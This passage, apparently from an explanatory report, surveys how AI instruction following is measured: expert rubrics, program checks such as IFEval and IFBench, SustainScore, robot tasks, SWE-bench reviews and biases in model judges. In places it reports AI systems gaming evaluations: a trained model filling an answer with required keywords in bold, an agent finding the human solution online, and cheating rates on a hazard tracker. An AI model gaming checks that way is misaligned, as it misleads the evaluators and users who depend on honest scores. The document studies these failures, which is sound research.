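| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 31.5% | 47.3% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27.8% | 41.7% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 27.8% | 39.5% | 42.8% |

All 11 models tested gained between 13 and 30 points by the third attempt. The models are old now, but the changes in their ranking show why the extra attempts are informative. The two Qwen models were level at first and finished more than four points apart. Reasoning gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 12-point advantage on the first attempt but less than 4 points on the third. Wang and colleagues think that the feedback and earlier answers partly substitute for the model's own reasoning. Some of the improvement may also come from having another try, and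 measuring how much would require a run without feedback.

Meeseeks doesn't test unstated requirements, however. Wang and colleagues removed every subjective requirement to keep the grading reliable. One example prompt asks for 32 informal and 40 formal comments on a financial services video, each seven words long. The listed requirements cover the two quantities and the length, but not whether the comments suit the video. People often discover what they want by seeing a draft that lacks it, so the same procedure could work for the manager's request if the assistant learned only after its first draft that the client doesn't yet know about a delay.

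### Professional tasks

ComplexConstraints is meant to capture what a competent professional would understand without being told. Experts wrote its 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026, *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*). Each prompt has 10 to 40 criteria, and the experts labelled each criterion as explicit or implicit and as objective or subjective.

In one prompt, four members of a film crew test positive for COVID in the second week of a shoot. The system has to write a memo to the crew, list the people exposed, reschedule the indoor scenes and write to the bond company, which guarantees that the film will be finished. The crew and the bond company need to know different things, and the memo mustn't name the people who are sick. This prompt has 33 criteria. Another asks for a weekly schedule for an Indian restaurant. Surge AI, the company behind the benchmark,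 explains implicit requirements with a similar case in which some staff observe religious dietary rules, and the system shouldn't need to be told that they can't be assigned to prepare pork.

Writing such criteria requires first deciding what the user meant. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, someone wants to get better at Spanish, but the same message includes a fluent summary of a Spanish-language article on economics. If the rubric covered only the literal request, it would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. The experts therefore read several models' answers and restate in their own words what the user wants and why before writing the criteria. A second expert reviews each prompt.

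Surge AI sells this kind of data to AI developers. It helped Meta build AdvancedIF and also made 1,000 similar prompts for training. Surge AI therefore benefits if developers conclude that their models need expert-written rubrics, which is a reason to be careful with its broader claims about what the benchmark measures.

In June 2026, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 40.4% of the tasks. A later leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists Gemini 4 Hydrogen first with 73.7%. The improvement on single criteria was probably much smaller. If each task had 20 criteria and failures were independent, a model would need to meet each criterion about 95.6% of the time to pass 40.4% of tasks, and about 98.5% to pass 73.7%. The pass rates also combine explicit and implicit criteria, so they don't show whether models got better at inferring what users want or just at keeping track of long lists.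 To find out, outsiders would have to sort the criteria into explicit and implicit again, because the public file described in Surge AI's dataset card omits those labels.

The DAYJOB tests require more inference, because the agents must work out what a client needs before doing the work. On the law version, Gemini 4 Hydrogen scores only 9.7% and GPT 6 Astra scores 36.6%. GPT 6 Astra scores 70.8% on ComplexConstraints, so doing well on that test doesn't guarantee success on a less complete brief. The two models are nearly level on the finance version, at 38.5% and 37.3%, so knowledge of law and skill with legal documents may explain some of the gap between them on law.

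### Instructions for robots

Instructions to robots also leave requirements unstated. Someone who tells a robot to "put the banana on the green plate" expects the cup beside the plate to stay upright. *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) tests robots with instructions that a model generates from a camera image of whatever is on the table. The model rates each task's difficulty from 1 to 10 and writes a rubric of two to four yes-or-no questions. After the robot's attempt, the model writes the next task for the scene as the robot left it, so nobody has to reset the objects.

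| Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| Easy (1–4) | put the banana on the green plate |
| Medium (4.1–6) | center the cup on the plate |
| Hard (6.1–8) | turn the apple so its stem points up |
| Expert (8.1–10) | open the drawer, put the marker inside, close it, then stack the cubes |

For a marker that belongs in a cup, the questions might be whether the robot grasped the marker, lifted it and got it into the cup. The questions are weighted, so a robot that lifts the marker and then drops it gets partial credit. DreamZero, the best of five robot control systems, earned an average of 38.5% of the available credit and fully completed 13.1% of its tasks.

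A second model grades the robots by watching the video and answering one question at a time, without seeing the instruction. It agreed with people on 90.7% of 1,454 judgments, but the robots failed most of the milestones, and people confirmed only two-thirds of those the grader credited. Since the grader answers only the listed questions, a robot could knock over the cup on its way to the plate and still earn full credit.

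### Can openness be measured in levels?

Counting stated requirements gives only a rough scale, but the tester knows what changes from one level to the next. Openness is harder to measure because it can mean that a request has many acceptable answers or that the system must infer what is acceptable. Either can be true without the other.

| | One right answer | Many acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
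| Requirements stated | a GAIA question | the venue floor plan |
| Requirements left to infer | the cheapest iPhone | the meeting write-up |

Having more acceptable answers can make a task easier. If the dinner host has no budget in mind, removing "under $60" from the instruction lets the assistant choose from more menus. The task gets harder only if the host still wants to spend less than $60 but doesn't say so.

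A tester could therefore build levels by starting with the full dinner request, deleting one more stated requirement at each level, and grading every answer against all five. The steps would still be very unequal, because the availability of clues matters more than the number of omissions. The assistant can find the vegetarian guest in last month's messages and might guess the budget from earlier dinners, but if nothing reveals that the host wants a table, no system can do better than chance.

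Some testers use labels instead of counts. The documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, includes a sample task from the ResearchRubrics benchmark with separate labels for conceptual breadth ("Simple"), logical nesting ("Intermediate") and exploration ("Medium"). Separate labels avoid adding up unlike things, but someone still has to decide what counts as "Medium".

Sandhu and colleagues put all kinds of difficulty on one scale, but a single scale can't rank tasks correctly for two systems if different tasks are hard for each. Their examples rate a simple transfer of an object as easy and precise turning as hard, yet three of the five control systems made more progress on tasks that involved turning or reorienting objects than on tasks that involved transfers. GR00T N1.7 averaged 33% on the turning and reorienting tasks and 23% on the transfer tasks, while π0.5 averaged 29% and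 37%. Many tasks involve several skills, so these results don't directly test the difficulty scores. Sandhu and colleagues use the scores mainly to compare systems on tasks of similar difficulty, which is a more modest use. They also note that difficulty depends on the scene. Putting a marker in a cup, for example, scored 2.0 in one scene and 2.2 in another, where the marker was harder to line up.

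A tester could instead ask ten people who know the situation to write down, independently, what a good answer needs. If they mostly agree, the request has a definite standard, even though nobody stated it, and if they don't, it has several. The tester could then rank requests by ambiguity, but an ambiguous request isn't always a difficult one. Levels of openness therefore make sense for comparing versions of the same request, but probably not for comparing unrelated tasks.

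### What a fixed list leaves out

Evaluators can make unstated requirements testable by listing them in a rubric that the system doesn't see. The system still has to infer the requirements, but verdicts are more consistent because the grader can work from the list.

It also limits the test to one interpretation of the request. The fluent Spanish reader may want economics vocabulary, corrections to the summary or practice with casual conversation. If the experts choose corrections, a system that offers conversation practice loses points even though some users would prefer it. Reading several models' answers first helps the experts notice other interpretations, but mainly the ones that appear in those answers.

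An assistant graded against a list gets no credit for a good idea that the list's writer didn't have. An assistant planning the dinner might notice that Friday is one guest's birthday and suggest a cake. A host would be pleased, but the list has no item for cake, and the extra words might break the length limit. Graders also still have to interpret words such as "concise" when a list includes them, as the disagreements in AgentIF-OneDay show.

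A system can also respond to a vague request by asking a question. Before writing up Friday's meeting, an assistant might ask whether the client knows about the delay. The manager could answer in a few seconds and avoid an embarrassing email. A rubric that covers only the finished write-up would give no points for the question. An assistant that guessed wrong about the delay could still score well if the rubric didn't include it.

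## Grading by program, and what programs miss

Testers can avoid arguments about what a user meant by including only requirements that a short program can check, as IFEval does. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how much such checks miss.

### From prompt to verdict

One of IFEval's 541 prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The tester stores the type of requirement (a word limit) and its number (487) with the prompt. After the model answers, a program counts the words and compares the total with 487. One model passed with an 11-word reply that gave a name, John Gamgee, along with a place and a year. The reply would also have passed with the wrong name, because the program doesn't check the name.

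Each of IFEval's 25 requirement types has a program like this. To write the prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three requirements to a simple request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, then checked every prompt by hand.

The verdicts are repeatable because nothing in the process depends on opinion or chance, but a repeatable verdict can still be wrong. Suppose an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold. The asterisks that mark bold text will make an exact comparison fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore also calculate a looser verdict,

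$$\text{loose verdict} = \max_{t=1,\dots,8}\ \text{check}\big(\text{edit}_t(\text{answer})\big)$$

The eight versions are the original answer and every combination of three edits: removing the bold and italic marks, deleting the first line (often "Sure, here it is") and deleting the last line (often "Hope it helps"). The answer passes if any version does. This raised GPT-4's task pass rate from 76.9% to 79.3%, so the strict rule had probably wrongly failed a few answers. But deleting a line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

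### Unfamiliar requirements

IFEval is saturated even for models well behind the best. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran it on 21 models in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 93.5% of individual requirements, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, met 90.7%.

Scores like these could mean that models have learned to follow precise instructions in general, or only that developers have trained them on the same 25 types of requirement. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which helps to distinguish the two by testing 58 new types. Most of its 300 prompts are built on previously unpublished requests from real chatbot conversations. An answer might have to contain twice as many statements as questions, include ten palindromes of at least five letters, or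 use only words whose length is a prime number. People checked that each requirement made sense for its prompt.

In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models were overfitted to IFEval, meaning that they had learned to meet its particular requirements but not to follow instructions in general. The low scores alone don't prove this, because the new requirements were also meant to be hard. Most people would struggle to write ten palindromes, even if they follow instructions well.

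The training experiments are better evidence. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a small open model, Tülu 3 8B, with program checks as the reward, and varied the numbers in the requirements. For example, they trained one version on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a version trained on the test's range. Both versions took the same test, so the difficulty of the requirements can't explain the difference. Training on a wider range worked at least as well as training on the test's own range.

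In another experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues added more and more of IFEval's types to the training data. The IFEval score rose, but the IFBench score changed much less. Developers do train on these types. They note that the technical report for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B mentions training data built from IFEval's list. IFEval++, a later variant, tests for the same weakness by making small changes to IFEval's prompts.

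IFBench scores have risen a good deal since. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 was first on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3%, ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%, a difference of about one prompt in 300. Grok 4.20 already had 82.9% when Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported on the results in May, so the top score had hardly moved in six months.

At that time IFBench was part of the Intelligence Index, the overall score that Artificial Analysis gives each model. Declan Jackson, who works there, told Ai2 that most tests in the index saturate within about six months but that IFBench had not. He thought this was partly because AI companies put more effort into training models to code and use tools, which seldom improves instruction following. Version 5.0 of the index uses nine other tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the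 company still runs IFBench but reports it separately.

A model's IFBench score can differ sharply from its overall standing, so it can mislead a buyer who treats it as a measure of general quality. In May, the leading Claude models scored between 54% and 59% on IFBench, even though Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the index.

### An answer made only of keywords

A requirement can conflict with the task itself. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice. A good recipe needs to repeat words like "add" and "the", so a model can pass the check only by writing a worse recipe.

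Training on program checks pushes models toward passing those checks. One prompt in the training experiments asked how much a flower shop should cut its price to make the most profit. It also required at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model repeated those five words in bold. Enough repetitions meet every requirement without answering the pricing question. This is surface compliance, like the empty code blocks in Constraint Saturation Evaluation, except that here it makes up the whole answer.

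Few answers were that bad, but the average answer also got worse. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well each answer handled the request, leaving out the added requirement, and it rated the model's answers higher before the training than after. Scores also fell on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
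|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on checks | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on program checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on checks and a quality score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other abilities as slight, but the AlpacaEval 2 score fell by more than a third. To remedy this, they added a reward model (last row), which is trained to score answers roughly as people would. An answer that passed a check earned a bonus if its quality score was above average and lost part of its reward otherwise. This restored most of the lost quality but erased three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. Someone who looked only at the first two columns would pick the middle version, which is the worst of the three at ordinary requests.

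### Requirements that the model already met

Qi and colleagues looked for less obvious damage. Suppose a model solves a math problem correctly in 80 words, using an equation and the word "total". The tester then repeats the problem, this time asking for about 80 words, an equation and the word "total". The model's first answer already met these requirements, so adding them should make no difference.

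The measure they built on this idea is SustainScore. Let *M(x)* be the model's answer to task *x*, and let *Jₓ* be 1 if an answer solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. Let *X* be the set of tasks that the model solves with no added requirements, and *C* the requirements taken from its own answer. Then

$$\text{SustainScore} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X,\; C \sim \mathrm{Gen}(M(x))}\big[\,J_x\big(M(x \oplus C)\big)\,\big]$$

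where *x* ⊕ *C* is the task with the requirements appended. In words, it is the share of previously solved tasks that the model still solves. A score of 100% means that the requirements did no harm.

Each task gets five requirements, covering length, keywords, method, style and structure. Scripts extract the length and keyword requirements from the model's answer, and a language model describes the other three. People checked 200 of these requirements and found that 97.5% matched the answers they came from.

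| Model | IFEval | SustainScore, math | SustainScore, multi-hop questions | SustainScore, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 94.0% | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.5% | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 84.5% | 73.0% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9% | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.7% | 92.9% | 78.9% | 61.2% |
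| GLM-Z1 32B | 90.5% | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% |

Multi-hop questions require the model to combine several facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average of all 21 models, but it failed 15% of the multi-hop questions it had previously answered correctly. The seven models in the table score within four points of each other on IFEval, but their code scores range from 38% to 93%. Code is probably fragile because a rule about word choice can affect names and commands that the program needs in order to run.

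In a further experiment on math problems, Qi and colleagues required 1 to 16 keywords in each answer. On average, eight models met more than 94% of these requirements but solved only 84% of the problems. A test like IFEval would measure only the first of these figures. The success rate fell mostly over the first five keywords, then levelled off.

Not all of this loss is due to the requirements. As a control, Qi and colleagues reworded some math prompts to make them longer without adding any requirements. Six models lost 5.4% of their solved problems on average, compared with 10.6% when the five requirements were added. The loss from rewording is thus about half of the total, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible. One likely reason for this loss is that the test starts only from problems that the model solved, and some of those successes were lucky. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among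 the six, lost just 3.3% in math, so its loss there may have little to do with the requirements. Qi and colleagues ran no such control for code, where the losses are much larger.

The programs that grade the tasks also reject some correct solutions. When Qi and colleagues read 50 failures, they found some in which the model had worked out the right answer but left out a unit or used the wrong format. Exact matching counts these as unsolved. SustainScore is useful for showing that IFEval scores hide large differences between models, but these grading errors make it less reliable as a measure of how much reasoning a model loses.

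### Banning a comma

Many open-ended requests have no solution to check, so a loss of quality is harder to notice. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons, adding one small ban at a time, such as no commas or no "the". The models obeyed most of the bans more than 90% of the time, so IFEval, which has its own comma check, would have scored them highly.

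A model judge then compared each answer with the same model's unrestricted answer and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic, on a scale from 1 to 10. For Llama 3.1 8B, the comma ban lowered the average rating from 9.25 to 6.75, a fall of 27%. In one example, its answer shrank from 685 tokens to 297. Averaged over all the bans, ratings fell by 14% to 48%, depending on the model and the judge. For some models, banning "the" lowered ratings about as much as banning commas, even though the word has nothing to do with layout.

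Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues checked whether the models had shortened their answers only by cutting padding. They used GPT-4o to list the factual claims in a sample of unrestricted answers and look for each one in the restricted version. Only 49.8% of the claims were still there. Ten people with scientific or technical training also compared 960 pairs of answers without knowing which was which. Their ratings for information, such as coverage and helpfulness, fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as their ratings for brevity and readability.

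The models could write fuller answers within the rules. Llama 3.1 8B kept 49% of the length of its unrestricted answer when it read the ban at the start, and 96% when it wrote freely first and then rewrote its answer to obey the ban. Mistral 7B rose from 52% to 91%, and Qwen 2.5 7B from 13% to 59%, though Qwen still struggled to avoid commas. Reading the ban at the start seems to have committed the models to a short answer right away.

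Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues blame instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The same bans had small, inconsistent effects on three models without this training, one of which did slightly better with the bans. The researchers think instruction tuning teaches a few standard layouts for a good answer, and that a model that can't use them gives a minimal answer instead. An ordinary business rule can have the same effect. Telling Qwen 2.5 7B to skip opening remarks such as "Certainly!" cut its average answer from 448 words to 113.

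The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, lost more than its 8B relative, so size alone doesn't seem to help. But many newer models reason before they answer, so they can plan or draft first and may lose less.

A model judge can also miss the problem if it grades each answer alone. When the judge graded Llama 3.1 8B's answers one at a time, it recorded an average drop of 3.5%. When the same judge graded each answer beside the unrestricted one, it recorded a drop of 23.4%. Each short answer was accurate and well written, and without the unrestricted answer for comparison, nothing showed the judge what was missing.

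### Code that passes its tests

Programs also usually grade the work of AI agents that write software. A software test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, the agent has to fix a problem reported in an open-source project. The tests come from the human programmer's original fix.

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, compared this kind of grading with human review. METR gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the model's submissions and judged that none was ready to add to the project.

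Four of the 15 submissions passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not properly implement the main function. METR estimated that each would take 26 minutes to fix on average, while the original programmers had needed about 1.3 hours for a typical task. So the agent's work was useful but incomplete. Four submissions is a very small sample, and both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards than most software needs.

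METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with SWE-bench Verified. Four people who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR scored the models relative to that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%.

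Even after this adjustment, the reviewers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the tests. Some of the rejected changes were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the software or failed to solve the reported problem.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark. Its article *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark was increasingly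 contaminated, meaning its tasks or solutions had got into training data.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write them to confirm one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. Some newer benchmarks combine tests with other kinds of grading. FrontierCode 2.0, which makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's current index, uses tests, a rubric and a model judge to estimate whether a project would accept a change. It gives no credit to a change that fails any essential check.

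An agent can also pass by cheating. METR hid the tests from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in several runs the model found the human programmer's solution online, and METR had to exclude those runs. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Cheating rates on it ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

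### What an exact check is good for

Programs are still much better than models at grading the narrow things they cover. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested graders on 160 prompts with requirements such as avoiding the letter "u". Each prompt came with four answers, only one of which met the requirement, so guessing would find it 25% of the time. The best reward model listed found it 66.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.9% and Claude Opus 4 41.9%. Newer models are probably better at this, but a program can check for the letter "u" quickly, cheaply and without error.

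The narrow requirements that a program can check are what matter most to some users. If a web form accepts at most 200 characters, a 210-character description won't fit, however well written it is. Similarly, software that reads only one format can't use an answer written in another.

Exact checks are also useful for comparing versions of a model. When Pyatkin and colleagues changed the range of numbers in training and the score fell, they could be sure that the grading was the same for both runs.

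In METR's second study, failing a test was stronger evidence about the quality of the work than passing one. Reviewers looked at AI code changes that the tests had rejected on 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix on only one. A model that often fails a well-written check very likely has a real weakness, but a pass rules out only one fault and doesn't show that the work is good.

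Testers can keep the exact check and measure the quality of the work separately. Qi and colleagues, for example, counted both the keywords included and the problems solved. Quality is easy to measure when a task has a known solution, but a dinner plan doesn't have one, so a person or a model has to judge whether the meal is good.

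## Grading by rubric and model judge

Two people who mark the same dinner plan out of five may give it a 2 and a 4 because only one of them minds the missing table. To reduce such disagreements, *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single mark with a list of small yes-or-no questions. AdvancedIF and the rubric half of COMPLEXIF work in much the same way, with a language model answering the questions.

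### From a request to a score

One of InFoBench's 500 instructions asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews by ten different customers, five positive and five negative. Each review must begin with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and a two-sentence summary must follow the last one. An expert broke this instruction into eight questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews from ten customers, whether each review is a single sentence, and whether the summary captures the main points. A second expert checked the questions, and both had to agree that each one was clear and asked about only one thing.

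The judge reads the instruction and the answer, then replies yes or no to each question. A near miss counts as a no, so if nine reviews are one sentence long and the tenth has two sentences, the answer fails that question. InFoBench reports the requirement pass rate over all 2,250 questions. The answer with one overlong review would contribute seven yeses out of eight.

Some rubric questions still leave room for opinion. One instruction in the easier half of InFoBench asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one of the questions used to grade the response is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues found words like "helpful" hard to define, which is one reason they wrote the harder half themselves.

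Qin and colleagues also tested whether the yes-or-no questions make graders more consistent. Three language-processing experts graded five models' answers to 50 instructions, first with a mark from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. The researchers used each set of grades to work out which of any two answers an expert rated higher. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.284 for the marks and 0.532 for the questions. The experts always gave the marks first, so they knew the answers better in the second round, which may explain a little of the improvement.

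AdvancedIF (He et al.) applies the method to longer and messier requests. It uses 1,645 prompts of three kinds, all written by people. Many are conversations, and the criteria apply only to the last answer.

| Where the requirements are | Prompts | Average criteria | Average turns | GPT-5's task pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one message | 402 | 7.4 | 1 | 86.9% |
| In earlier turns of a conversation | 736 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 73.9% |
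| In a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions | 507 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 72.8% |

OpenAI's o3-mini is the judge. The score is the task pass rate, so the hotel answer would get no credit here. GPT-5 had the best average in November 2025, at 77.9%. Scores would probably be higher on ordinary requests, because He et al. kept only prompts that a model had already failed. They also avoided ambiguous requests, so their criteria are easier to judge than many that real users have in mind.

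### One overall preference

A tester can instead show a judge two answers and ask which is better. Nobody has to write criteria, and the judge can give credit for the birthday cake that isn't on any list. It can also notice missing content, as the judge in the comma experiment by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did once it saw both answers side by side. But a developer can't learn from a preference what went wrong, and the number of comparisons grows quickly if every pair of systems is compared. Five systems make 10 pairs, and 20 make 190.

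*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 842 instructions. People first checked about seven answers to each instruction against every requirement. One answer counted as better than another only if it met every requirement the other met and at least one more. Model judges then ranked the answers, either with a checklist or by comparing whole answers in pairs. The table shows how well each ranking matched the human one, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

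| Judge | With a checklist | By overall preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 | 0.054 |

A judge given the checklist has a built-in advantage, because the human ranking came from the same checklists. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better without it on single messages (0.589 against 0.561). When the requirements were spread over a conversation, it did much better with the checklist (0.599 against 0.460). The checklist probably helps mainly because the judge doesn't have to find the requirements itself.

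### Length, position and the judge's own writing

Judges may prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews the best-known cases. A judge can favor an answer because of where it appears, such as first (position bias), because it is longer, or because the judge wrote it.

Position bias has largely disappeared in recent judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found none in the five 2026 language models it tested, though all five favored longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no length bias in 21 judges, but it used only one comparison prompt and one definition of a length difference, and it warns against generalizing.

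The definition matters because extra length can be padding or content. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), all five judges usually, and correctly, preferred a complete answer to a cut-off version of it. When the extra text was filler, Claude and GPT-4o penalized the longer answer, while other judges still tended to favor it. A test that doesn't separate the two cases can wrongly classify a judge as biased or unbiased. Judges that grade images as well as text need more improvement, since *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that the order of the answers still affected many of them and that length affected them even more.

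Evidence on whether judges favor their own writing is mixed. *Judging the Judges* found that judges preferred some model families over others, but not consistently their own. Xu and colleagues saw no clear sign of self-preference in GPT-OSS 120B, which was both a judge and a contestant on COMPLEXIF. It scored itself 2.8 points above the average of the other two judges, but its scores for two unrelated weak models exceeded theirs by even more, and it marked strong models down.

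Claude Opus 4.6 was also both a judge and a contestant, and its scores look more suspicious. It rated the three Claude models an average of 7.6 points higher than the other two judges did, but the other 11 models only 4.8 points higher. A mild preference for its own family would produce this pattern, but Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the criteria, so the Claude models may simply interpret them the same way it does.

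Grading one answer at a time removes position bias, since there is no second answer. The judge can still give higher scores to long answers or a familiar style.

### Finding the broken requirement

Most answers meet most of their requirements, so a grader is useful mainly for finding the few that an answer breaks. Wen and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if the judge finds most of the violations and most of the violations it reports are real. The best of 22 judges, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.909 on met requirements and 0.681 on broken ones. People who hadn't helped build the benchmark scored 0.923 and 0.744.

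The 0.909 is less impressive than it looks, because about 75% of the requirements were met, and a judge that marked them all as met would score roughly 0.85. The score on broken requirements is more informative, and was as low as 0.151 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Judges were better at checking numbers and formats than at checking style or whether an answer suited a situation. They also did worse on answers from stronger models, whose faults are probably fewer and subtler. This is a problem for any benchmark meant to keep up with better models.

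*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem more clearly. It tested judges on 653 requirements from 141 instructions. People had labelled each requirement "yes", "partial" or "no". One instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the answer includes the words "near a lone tree". The judge should mark the requirement for two sentences as met and the requirement to avoid "e" as failed.

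People labelled 555 of the 653 requirements "yes". The table adds an imaginary judge that labels every requirement "yes". The balanced score is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so each label counts equally. The last column shows how many verdicts changed at least once when Lee and colleagues asked each question five times with random variation switched on.

| Judge | Accuracy | Balanced score | Verdicts that changed |
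|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 0.598 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 85.3% | 0.529 | 24.2% |
| Always "yes" | 85.0% | 0.306 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 84.8% | 0.603 | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 0.637 | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 0.585 | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.441 | 35.4% |

The imaginary judge would rank third in this table by accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less accurate but is the best at telling the three labels apart. Reasoning made Claude Haiku 4.5 more accurate but less consistent, so a tester can't assume that longer reasoning will make a judge more consistent.

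When people labelled a requirement "partial", the model judges tended to label it "yes". Yes-or-no grading has no middle label, and under InFoBench's rule a near miss should fail. If judges are as lenient with only two labels, many near misses will pass.

### Three judges, the same answers

Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same saved answers from 14 models. The average task pass rate was 68.1% with Claude as the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. Each model's highest and lowest scores differed by 5.0 to 8.7 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 by only 1.8 points. A developer who compared a score from one judge with an older score from another could easily mistake the change of judge for progress.

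Yet any two judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of all items. These figures include the roughly 2,000 items that programs graded, on which the judges couldn't differ. On the items the judges graded themselves, agreement was 93% to 94%. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because two judges that both answer yes most of the time will often match.

The counts below are invented to match the published figures for Claude and GPT-5.5, scaled to 1,000 items.

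| | GPT-5.5: yes | GPT-5.5: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: yes | 890 | 44 | 934 |
| Claude: no | 11 | 55 | 66 |
| Total | 901 | 99 | 1,000 |

The judges agree on 890 + 55 = 945 items, or 94.5%. If they handed out the same numbers of yeses and noes at random, they would agree on

$$0.934 \times 0.901 + 0.066 \times 0.099 \approx 0.848$$

or 84.8% of items. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judges cover:

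$$\kappa = \frac{0.945 - 0.848}{1 - 0.848} \approx 0.64$$

The table also shows what a kappa of 0.64 means in practice. Of the 110 items in which at least one judge finds a fault, both find it in only 55.

| Judges | Same verdict, all items | Same verdict, judged items | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 84.8% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS | 94.2% | 92.7% | 83.1% | 0.57 |
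| Claude and GPT-OSS | 94.5% | 93.1% | 85.2% | 0.53 |

Small differences between verdicts become larger differences between scores because a task has about five judged items on average, and changing one verdict can make the whole task fail.

The rankings barely changed from judge to judge, with correlations of at least 0.97 between any two judges. This is because a lenient judge gives nearly every model higher scores, and scattered disagreements average out over thousands of items. Models with similar scores can still swap places. Claude ranked Sonnet 4.6 above both Gemini models, while the other two judges ranked it below them.

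### Criteria that nobody asked for

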